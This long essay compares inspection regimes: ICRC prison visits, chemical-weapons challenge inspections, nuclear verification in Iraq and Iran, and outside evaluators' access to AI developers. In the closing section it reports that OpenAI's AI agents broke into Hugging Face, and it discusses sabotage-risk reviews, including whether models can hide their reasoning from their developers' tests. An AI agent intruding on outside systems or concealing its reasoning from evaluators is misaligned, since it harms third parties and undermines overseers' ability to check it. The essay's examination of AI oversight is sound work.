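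The government released photographs of the meeting but would not say where it took place. Suu Kyi's son, Kim Aris, had been campaigning for proof that she was well. He welcomed the visit but said he still had no independent confirmation of her condition, according to The Korea Herald's *Myanmar's detained former leader Aung San Suu Kyi has rare meeting*. A spokesman for the opposition warned against treating the visit as progress on human rights. The delegate who spoke to her could not tell either of them what the visit had found, because the ICRC shares its findings only with the authorities holding her.

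## What the inspector keeps secret, and when it speaks out

The delegate who met Suu Kyi was following a rule called bilateral confidentiality. The ICRC reports its findings only to the party it has inspected, as long as that party responds to them. The rule binds the government too. Officials may share a report within their ministry and with other parts of the executive that have to act on it, but not with parliament or the courts. According to the ICRC, the restriction also covers minutes and internal emails that repeat the report's contents.

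The ICRC calls bilateral confidentiality a "functional necessity", a way to keep access to prisons and keep officials talking. It still discloses a good deal that threatens neither. For example, it publishes how many people it visits, and former prisoners can ask it for a certificate stating where and when they were held. It issued 39,743 of these certificates in 2004, according to Aeschlimann.

Bilateral confidentiality also differs from source anonymity. It keeps the public from learning what a guard did, whereas anonymity hides from the guard which prisoner complained about him. An inspector could publish a damning report without identifying any witnesses, and the ICRC can name a prisoner in a confidential letter to a minister if the prisoner agrees.

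### The argument for silence

The ICRC argues that it protects more people by staying silent than it would by going public. Governments and armed groups are more willing to admit an inspector who won't expose them, so silence keeps delegates in places that nobody else can enter. Once inside, delegates can persuade officials to treat prisoners better.

The ICRC sold its camp reports to the public during the First World War, and the belligerents kept admitting its delegates, even though fear of exposure (e in the earlier sum) plausibly keeps inspectors out. Those reports dealt mostly with living conditions, and each government could use them to check on its own captured soldiers. A government that tortures political prisoners gets no comparable benefit from a published report.

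Private persuasion works better on some officials than on others. A prison director who doesn't know that his guards are stealing medicine may welcome a quiet warning, but a minister who ordered beatings already knows about them. Aeschlimann writes that appeals to officials' sense of responsibility work if the officials have at least some political will to act, and that other governments or public pressure can sometimes create that will. So by the ICRC's account, public pressure can help when a confidential letter has failed.

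The ICRC largely concedes that the hardest claim to check is that silence protects more people overall. Its delegates leave some problems out of their reports to concentrate on those they have a realistic chance of fixing. This may help prisoners, but even an official who reads a mild report can't conclude that the prison is in good order.

The ICRC also keeps what it learns confidential because prisoners won't talk if they expect guards to punish them for it. This justifies protecting sources, but only the captor's reaction can justify withholding general findings.

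### From a private letter to a public condemnation

The ICRC stays silent only if the authorities take its recommendations into account. *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), which replaced guidelines from 1981, sets out what happens when they don't. The ICRC published the document partly so that governments could predict its behaviour.

Delegates first raise problems with the officials directly responsible and may then go to their superiors. If private talks fail, the ICRC may discreetly ask another government to use its influence, and may share confidential information with that government if it expects the information to stay secret. It can also announce publicly, in general terms, that its dialogue with a party is going badly. One purpose of such an announcement is to stop people from mistaking the ICRC's silence for approval. The ICRC's complaint in 2022 that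 it could not reach all prisoners of war in Russia and Ukraine looks like an example.

A public condemnation goes further, because the ICRC then declares that a particular party has broken the law. It reserves this for cases that meet four conditions:

- The violations are major, and they are repeated or likely to be.
- Delegates have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established that they happened and how extensive they are.
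- Confidential representations have failed to stop them, and so have any attempts to enlist outside help.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The ICRC has the most discretion over the last of these. It considers people's long-term interests as well as their immediate ones, so it can stay silent about abuse to protect future visits. But the guidelines also state that its responsibility is greater when it witnesses very serious events that the public doesn't know about. Captors often want to hide these events most, so the ICRC is most likely to lose access by speaking out when its duty to do so is greatest.

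A government might also publish only the flattering parts of a report. The ICRC reserves the right to respond by publishing all the information it has. This threat should deter officials from quoting selectively, but it doesn't apply to an official who only mentions that the Red Cross visits his prison, as General Miller did at Guantánamo. The ICRC would have to make a public statement about its access to correct the impression left by such a remark.

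### Delegates as witnesses

A camp commander may worry less about newspapers than about a delegate testifying in court. In 1999, prosecutors at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wanted a former ICRC interpreter to testify against Blagoje Simić and four other men. The charges included murder, torture and deportation of civilians in Bosnia. The interpreter had accompanied delegates to detention sites and to a prisoner exchange. He had contacted the prosecutors himself and was willing to testify, but the ICRC objected.

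The judges excluded his evidence in the ICTY's *Decision on the Prosecution Motion Under Rule 73* (1999). Two of the three reasoned that the Geneva Conventions, by giving the ICRC the job of visiting prisoners, also gave it the means to do that job. Those means include confidentiality, since captors would be reluctant to let in people who might later testify. The two judges concluded that, by ratifying the Conventions, 188 states had accepted that ICRC staff would not testify, and that customary law protected the ICRC as well. They treated the protection as absolute, so a court may not weigh it against the importance of the evidence.

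The evidence for this was rather thin. The ICRC relied mainly on sworn statements from one of its senior officials and from General Sir Rupert Smith, who had commanded UN troops in Bosnia. It also submitted nine letters from prominent people who believed testimony would harm its work. It admitted that its prediction was "incapable of complete verification", because it had not testified in court. Three delegates had answered written questions from the defence at Nuremberg in 1946, but the ICRC said their answers contained nothing specific about the crimes charged.

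In a separate ICTY (1999) opinion, Judge David Hunt doubted that the protection was absolute. Suppose an ICRC employee's evidence is vital to prove that a defendant is innocent. Under the majority's rule, the court would have to convict him unless the ICRC chose to let its employee speak. Hunt compared this with the rule protecting police informers. Courts conceal informers' names because other informers would stop coming forward, but some legal systems make an exception when a name is needed to establish innocence. He also thought a court might need ICRC evidence to prove guilt in a trial of exceptional importance. Even so, he would have excluded the interpreter's evidence, according to the extracts in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Simic et al.*

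Hunt's objection is strongest when the defendant is innocent, because he would lose his liberty to protect visits to other people. But a camp commander can't know in advance what a future court will consider vital, so under Hunt's exception the ICRC could no longer promise him that its staff would never testify against his side's wishes. The damage might be small if courts made exceptions very rarely.

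The states that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) wrote the protection into Rule 73 of its *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* (2023). If the judges consider ICRC information to be of great importance to a case, they must consult the ICRC, which can still refuse to disclose it. The judges may use the same facts if they get them from someone else.

An American military judge at Guantánamo gave the ICRC less protection in 2013. Prosecutors had argued that defence lawyers did not need to monitor conditions in the prison, partly because ICRC delegates visited it regularly. The lawyers, who represented Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and four other men facing the death penalty, then asked for the ICRC's correspondence with the government. The judge found that American law gave the correspondence no absolute privilege and ordered the government to give it to him to review under seal, according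 to the text in Dvaladze's *United States of America, Military Commissions Trial Judiciary, Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*.

Delegates kept visiting Guantánamo afterwards, but this was a weak test of the ICRC's prediction, because a judge of the detaining state read the letters in private. A commander has more to fear from a delegate who testifies against him in his enemy's court.

### The appeal the ICRC did not make

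In the summer of 1942 the ICRC drafted a public appeal about the conduct of the war. It covered the bombing of civilians, the tightening blockade, prisoners of war whom the 1929 convention did not protect, and the deportation and massacre of civilians. Jean Pictet, who drafted it, later said in an interview held by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that by October people in Geneva knew "deep down that terrible things were happening" in certain camps.

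The Committee decided against the appeal on 14 October. François Bugnion, an ICRC director, gives its reasons in *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 address. Even the members most in favour thought an appeal would change nothing. The Committee feared for its work with prisoners of war and did not want to embarrass the Swiss government. Philip Etter, who belonged to both the government and the Committee, helped turn the decision against the appeal. Three weeks later, Carl-Jakob Burckhardt told an American consul that Hitler had ordered the Reich made "free of Jews". He added that since there was nowhere to send them, this could mean only one thing.

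The silence gained very little for the people in the concentration camps. The ICRC kept asking to visit them and met "a categorical refusal", according to its own history of the period. Its delegates continued to visit British and American prisoners of war. But Germany also wanted the Allies to treat captured Germans well, so a public appeal may have put those visits at less risk than the Committee feared.

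Nobody can say whether an appeal would have saved lives. Jacques Moreillon, a senior ICRC official, doubted it would have helped, according to JTA's *Red Cross Admits Failing to Save Jews During War*. He also argued that the ICRC's information in October 1942 was mostly indirect and incomplete. But he later conceded that in some countries the ICRC had not tried every possible way to protect more victims. In 1997 the ICRC's archives director, George Willemin, called its silence "the heart of the moral failure", as JTA reported at the time.

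Bugnion blames the ICRC more for being timid in private. Its leaders made no high-level approach on behalf of the victims until the summer of 1944. They could have written to Hitler or Himmler, or sent Burckhardt to Berlin, without going public. This criticism is more damaging because confidentiality is usually defended as a way for an intermediary to press harder in private. The ICRC gave up the public appeal in 1942 and then hardly used private pressure.

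### When the findings came out

ICRC delegates visited Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, in October 2003. They found prisoners held naked in dark cells, broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. In February 2004 the ICRC gave the occupying powers a confidential report on abuse across Iraq. In April American television broadcast soldiers' photographs of the abuse, and in May the Wall Street Journal published the ICRC's report.

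The ICRC objected to the leak, but its delegates went on visiting people in American custody in Iraq. More awkwardly for the ICRC, its private complaints had apparently not prompted a criminal investigation. The army opened one in January 2004, after a soldier handed over the photographs from inside the prison, which the public had not yet seen.

The other major leak concerned the 14 prisoners whom the CIA had moved to Guantánamo in 2006. Delegates interviewed them, and in February 2007 the ICRC told the US government that its treatment of them amounted to torture. The journalist Mark Danner published the findings in 2009, and the visits again continued. President Obama had already ordered American agencies that January to notify the ICRC of detainees held in armed conflicts and give it timely access to them, so the government had its own reasons to keep cooperating.

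Leaks are an imperfect test because the ICRC didn't choose to publish, and a government may blame its own officials rather than the ICRC. Leaks can still interrupt visits. In January 1960 Le Monde printed parts of a confidential ICRC report on French detention camps in Algeria, and delegates did not return to the camps for about a year.

The ICRC deliberately broke its silence on Myanmar in June 2007, when its president, Jakob Kellenberger, accused the government of forcing thousands of detainees to carry supplies for the army. He also condemned the destruction of villagers' food near the Thai border. The ICRC's prison visits had stopped eighteen months earlier, so it had no ongoing visits to lose by speaking out. The government still let the ICRC repair prisons the following year, so it did not retaliate by ending all cooperation.

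The ICRC tends to condemn a party publicly after private dialogue has failed, and by then it has often lost its access. We therefore can't learn much from its record about what it would lose by speaking out while visits are going well.

### Those who publish

Some of the French doctors who founded Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in 1971 had worked for the Red Cross during Nigeria's civil war and disliked its reluctance to speak out. MSF treats patients and also claims the right to speak publicly about what its staff see, which it calls bearing witness. Its president said that "silence can certainly kill" when MSF accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999.

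MSF has lost access because it spoke out. Ethiopia expelled its French section in 1985 after the section denounced the government's forced resettlement of famine victims. In March 2009 Sudan expelled 13 foreign aid organisations, including two MSF sections, when the ICC issued an arrest warrant for President Omar al-Bashir. The government accused them of helping the court. MSF denied it, but the suspicion was enough to get the two sections expelled. The ICRC stayed in Sudan. This fits its argument that governments are less afraid of an organisation whose staff don't testify, although other differences between the ICRC and MSF may also have mattered.

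The cases also differ in what the host controls. MSF's doctors can learn about a massacre from patients in a clinic or a refugee camp across the border. A delegate can't interview a prisoner unless the government lets her in, and if it expels her, there may be nobody to replace her.

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) both enters prisons and often publishes its findings. Aeschlimann notes that its founding treaty, which Council of Europe members drew up in 1987, adopted the ICRC's conditions for visits. A state that ratifies the treaty must admit the committee to any place where a public authority detains people. The committee tells the government that it intends to visit the country, but it can then arrive at a particular prison unannounced.

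The committee's reports are confidential until the state asks for publication, which most states now do. A state can withhold a report or have its reply published alongside it, but it can't rewrite the findings, whereas AI developers have been able to request redactions. If a government won't cooperate or improve conditions, the committee can decide by a two-thirds vote to issue a public statement without the government's consent. It did this over Turkey in 1992 and 1996, and over Russian abuses in Chechnya in 2001, 2003 and 2007, and it continued to visit both countries.

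These visits are good evidence that an inspector can sometimes condemn a government and still get back into its prisons. Turkey and Russia had already agreed to inspections by treaty, so refusing the next one would have meant breaking or leaving the treaty and losing some standing in Europe. The CPT's experience does not show that states would accept an inspector who published everything, because governments decided whether its ordinary reports were published.

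Confidentiality therefore probably matters most where a party can end visits with little consequence, as a government can in a civil war or a rebel group can at any time. A treaty right reduces the need for confidentiality only if refusing access has serious consequences. Treaties oblige Russia to admit the ICRC to its prisoner-of-war camps, yet Russia still refuses, even though the ICRC would keep its findings private. In 2025 Russia passed a law to withdraw from the European torture convention, having let the CPT publish only a handful of its reports.

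## How weapons inspectors see enough without learning too much

A weapons inspector may have to look at the secret itself, whereas a prison visitor wants to see people, and the captor usually keeps its military secrets elsewhere. For example, a plant that makes insecticide could also make nerve agent, but its owner has legitimate reasons to hide the recipe. Inspection rules known as managed access let the host shield secrets unrelated to the question being checked, as long as it finds another way to answer that question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has unusually detailed rules for managed access.

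### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, routinely inspects plants that governments have declared. A challenge inspection is meant for the plant that nobody declared. Any member state can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The rules are in Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Suppose state A suspects state B of making nerve agent at a fertiliser works:

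1. **Request.** A tells the OPCW which site it means, which rule it thinks B is breaking, and why. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, so a member who doesn't turn up in effect votes to inspect.
2. **Notice.** B learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. No citizen of A or B may serve on the team. A may send an observer, and if B turns the observer away, the final report records it.
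3. **Perimeter.** A has drawn a line around the site on a map. B can propose another line, which must enclose all of A's. If B and the inspectors can't agree, they go to the site and argue there for up to 72 hours, after which B's line stands. Meanwhile the inspectors photograph and log the vehicles that leave, and they may search lorries.
4. **Entry.** B must let the team in no later than 108 hours after it lands. The inspection may last 84 hours, unless B agrees to more.
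5. **Shielding.** B may remove papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists. It may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings but choose which ones.
6. **Alternatives.** For everything it shields, B must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it isn't hiding a violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
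7. **Report.** The inspectors state what they found and how far B cooperated. B can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the report, but the OPCW decides. The final report goes to every member state.

Random selective access works because the host can't predict which buildings inspectors will choose. If B has 20 buildings and keeps its nerve agent in one of them, inspectors who pick five have a 25 per cent chance of entering that building. If the evidence is spread over three buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them is about 60 per cent. B keeps 15 buildings closed, but it would have to clean all 20 to be sure of hiding the evidence. With the nerve agent in one building, picking seven would raise the chance to 35 per cent, just above the one-third detection rate that was enough in the earlier example of a state that arms slowly.

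The time limits favour the host, which may have four and a half days after the team lands before having to open a door. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records a 2002 workshop where experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection and found several ways to cheat. A host can propose a much larger perimeter, which gives it more places to hide things. Inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so an employee could drive home with the incriminating files. To protect commercial secrets, the OPCW also uses "blinding" software that removes part of each chemical analysis, which the experts thought made sampling much less useful.

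British officials who had run practice inspections at government sites were more encouraging. They concluded that with careful preparation they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also learned that a host can be too helpful, because the inspectors began to suspect they were being led. In one exercise the hosts shut an over-curious observer in a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

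### A right that nobody has used

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW carried out more than 5,500 other inspections in over 80 countries between 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. It has still kept a team ready for a challenge inspection, and its director-general briefed the Executive Council on its preparations in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022).

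By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at Guantánamo, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. The reasons Tucker mentions are political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Protecting sources involves a version of the trade-off between transparency and security, except that here the accuser has the secret. The accuser has to say what it suspects and why when it requests an inspection, and the accused state may be able to work out who told it.

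An accuser also risks embarrassment. If inspectors spend 84 hours at a site and find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence, even if it moved the evidence the week before. In 2017 the United States said Syria had launched a chemical attack from its Shayrat air base. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, noted that the United States showed little interest in having outsiders inspect the base, while Syria and Russia kept asking for a visit. After another attack, at Douma in 2018, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

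The right to request an inspection may deter cheating even if no one has used it, because a government planning a secret plant can't be sure its rivals never will. But the deterrent weakens each time a government accuses another of cheating and doesn't request an inspection.

### A device that answers yes or no

Shrouds work when the secret and the suspected violation are in different places. They don't help with checking a nuclear warhead, because the inspector has to confirm that the object is a warhead without learning how it is built. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, and anyone who sees the full measurements of this radiation learns a lot about the design.

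An information barrier is a device that takes this measurement, compares it with an agreed standard inside a sealed computer, and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The standard can be a list of properties. In the late 1990s American, Russian and international experts agreed on a few for plutonium, such as whether it is weapons-grade and whether its mass is above a threshold. In 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated a prototype to Russian visitors on a real weapon component. Britain and Norway later built a simpler barrier and tried it in a 2009 exercise, using radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The lights worked in both trials, but a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass the same test as a warhead.

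The alternative is to compare the object with a warhead known to be real. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed firing neutrons through both objects and counting how many reach each of a set of detectors on the far side. The counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the number that will bring a real warhead's total to, say, 1,000. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, the host preloads it with 700. An identical warhead then produces 1,000 at every detector, apart from random noise, and the inspector learns only that the two objects match. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through to that same detector produces 1,100 there.

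The host might try to load one set of detectors to suit the fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set to use on which object, so a cheat has a one in two chance of being caught each time. After five rounds, the chance of escaping is one in 32. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and two colleagues tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and it detected when an arrangement had changed. The cubes are much simpler than a warhead, and someone still has to show that the reference warhead is genuine.

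With all of these devices, the host worries that the inspector has hidden a recorder in the box, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the green light. The host won't let the inspector take a device home to check once it has measured a warhead, so the two sides can build several identical units together and let the inspector choose one to take apart and another to use. No arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead.

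### Iraq: inspectors who needed their host's enemies

After Iraq was driven out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the inspectors were satisfied, and American and British aircraft patrolled its skies.

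UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Iraq disclosed its weapons programmes slowly and under pressure. Its first declaration was three pages long and its last was over 10,000, according to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021). Iraq denied that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995, by which time inspectors had shown that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. It did not admit filling weapons with biological agents until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

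UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it had no good evidence that they were gone.

An inspector needs tips to find what a government is hiding, and the governments with the best tips were Iraq's enemies. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. Member governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. From the mid-1990s UNSCOM also listened, with foreign help, to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved files before its inspectors arrived.

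In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping to collect intelligence on Saddam's security. In March the Post added that American agents had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. American officials said they had been helping the inspectors. Both accounts can be largely true, because Saddam's guards also hid the weapons files, so a recording of them could help both the inspectors and anyone planning to overthrow him.

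By then UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq. They flew out on 16 December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Some of the bombs hit the headquarters and barracks of Saddam's security forces. Whether or not UNSCOM's work had helped to pick the targets, Iraq had good reason to think it had, and never let UNSCOM back.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them nothing in return. This lowered p, the chance of a leak in the earlier sum.

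Lowering p did not persuade Iraq to admit UNMOVIC. Iraq kept the inspectors out for nearly three years and admitted them in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. In less than four months, they carried out more than 700 inspections and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making banned chemical or biological weapons. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, and its searchers later found no stockpiles.

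### Iran: an inspection that could guide the next attack

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has a safeguards agreement under which it declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-nation board found Iran in breach of that agreement because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

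The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which said no state could lawfully suspend it. Iran attributed the suspension to safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Under the new law, the government decided on each inspection request together with Iran's Supreme National Security Council, a spokesman told the Iranian news agency ABNA.

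There have been two serious attempts to restore access. In September 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, Grossi told the IAEA's board (IAEA, 2025), but they never reached the bombed ones. On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. These dates come from what the Iranian outlet Tabnak presented as the text of a November 2026 IAEA report.

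The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting Iran's enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Grossi said inspections would go ahead and he was working on the practical terms, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, three weeks after signing it.

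In September the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such step in 20 years. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action there, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what is left.

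By November 2026 inspectors in Iran were visiting only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further strikes (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while the agency refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

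Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to the Savage Minds newsletter *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Iran has not published evidence comparable to the press reports about UNSCOM. Its enemies also had spies and satellites, so the accuracy of the bombing is little evidence that the IAEA shared information with them.

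Iran's fear about future inspections is more reasonable, and doesn't depend on anyone at the IAEA being disloyal. In November 2025 the board, which includes the United States, asked Grossi to report on Iran's enriched uranium, including its location, quantity and chemical form. An honest inspector who followed her instructions would therefore tell one of the attackers where to strike. In the earlier sum, s is now the loss of whatever survived the bombing, and p is close to 1.

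Managed access could in principle reduce this danger. The IAEA could tell its board how much uranium it had counted and sealed without disclosing the location. Grossi has said the agency is ready to consider Iran's legitimate security concerns, and he has urged Iran to take "technical and gradual measures" towards the inspectors' return. A December 2026 editorial in *The Jewish Press* replied to Iran that transparency is the surest protection against attack. The events of June 2025 weaken that argument, because Israel bombed Iran while inspectors were still working there, although Iran had by then left the IAEA's questions about undeclared sites unanswered for years.

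Some of Iran's other conditions have little to do with leaks. One is a condemnation from the IAEA, which would not make Iran's uranium harder to find. Iran's deputy foreign minister also tied access to a permanent end to the war and to Iranian demands on Washington, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper. Iran seems to be withholding access to win concessions, and doubt about its uranium strengthens its bargaining position. It may also be hiding material that it wants to keep. Its refusal is consistent with fear of leaks, bargaining and concealment, and only an inspection could rule out concealment.

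### What compulsion adds

Threats can get inspectors in quickly. In 1991 the first nuclear inspectors reached Iraq about six weeks after the ceasefire resolution. In 2002 inspections began 19 days after the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for access within days, but only if a member asks for it. The IAEA has been waiting 17 months for access to Iran's bombed sites.

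Iran has faced heavier force than Iraq did in 2002, but it has closed its sites instead of opening them. A threat raises r, the harm a party risks by refusing, only if the party believes that agreeing will spare it. Iraq could hope that admitting Blix would prevent an invasion. Iran had inspectors in the country when it was bombed, and since then threats have mainly given it a reason to hide what survived.

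The Security Council's authority doesn't achieve much by itself either. After the IAEA board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to cooperate and repeatedly imposed sanctions when it didn't, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council suspended those sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal, and they returned in 2025. The Council is unlikely to add more now that Russia and China are on Iran's side.

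Compulsion is worse at producing candour. Iraq let inspectors in and then lied to them for four years about biological weapons. In September 1991 its soldiers held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not return documents about the nuclear programme. The inspectors learned the truth from import records, defectors and intercepted messages, and their dependence on such sources exposed them to the charge of spying. States that accept inspection by treaty usually begin by declaring what they have, so inspectors can spend more time checking and less time hunting. But these states also tend to have less to hide, and a treaty member can still leave things out of its declaration, as Iran's unexplained uranium traces suggest.

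Inspection access under a treaty has lasted longer than access gained through threats. UNSCOM worked in Iraq for less than eight years, and UNMOVIC's inspections ended within four months. Both left just before attacks by the states whose threats had helped get them in. Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974 and has survived a revolution, a war with Iraq and two rounds of bombing. Iran still says it is committed to carrying out the agreement in full once conditions allow, and it has continued to admit inspectors to Bushehr.

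However, the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. On 12 November 2026, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving, according to The Insider. If Iran left, the IAEA would lose most of its legal basis for asking to return.

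## What access AI developers have given outside evaluators

Outside evaluators see only what they have negotiated with an AI developer. The developer can end that access by letting the contract lapse, whereas Iran would have to leave a treaty to end inspections permanently. Until the autumn of 2026, these contracts mostly covered documents and remote tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then agreed to let evaluators' staff work inside the companies. Both call this embedding, but the terms differ so much that it is hard to tell from the word what an evaluator can see.

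### Documents and remote tests

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for both companies for years. It is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, though they have given it model access and usage credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR reviewed the full draft and the version that Anthropic had redacted for the public. It also asked questions and obtained additional unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times during the review.

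METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident in some of its reasons. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that this claim was vague about which tasks counted, and that the model could in theory follow harmful "instincts" without Anthropic's tests revealing them. METR also judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. That judgment is useful because people who see only the redacted version can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

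However, METR started from Anthropic's own account. An evaluator who works from a developer's report can find a bad argument in it much more easily than an incident it leaves out. A prison visitor would be in the same position if she could read the governor's annual report and ask him about it, but could not walk through the cells.

METR repeated the exercise in March 2026, when it reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May it did much the same for a section on the risk that Claude might automate AI research (METR, 2026). Both times it published its original and updated reviews with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can follow what changed between drafts, which they cannot do with a confidential prison report.

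Outside testing at OpenAI usually meant testing a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it queried the model online, with no need for a site visit. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without some of the safeguards), and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out its answer. OpenAI also updated its written answers to a METR questionnaire.

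METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers still can't tell whether OpenAI's staff changed anything.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate on site. They had two days at first, but OpenAI asked them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

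That was not enough to read the records. The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones is not a friendly source, since its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but here it quotes the investigators' own complaints.

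OpenAI gave the investigators access and let them return, but their main constraint was time. A Red Cross delegate can interview a fair share of the people in a prison, whereas a developer's agents can produce more text in a week than a team could read in a year. Permission to look at everything is therefore much less useful without enough staff and time to use it.

### Anthropic admits METR

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

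Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to NDTV, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend).

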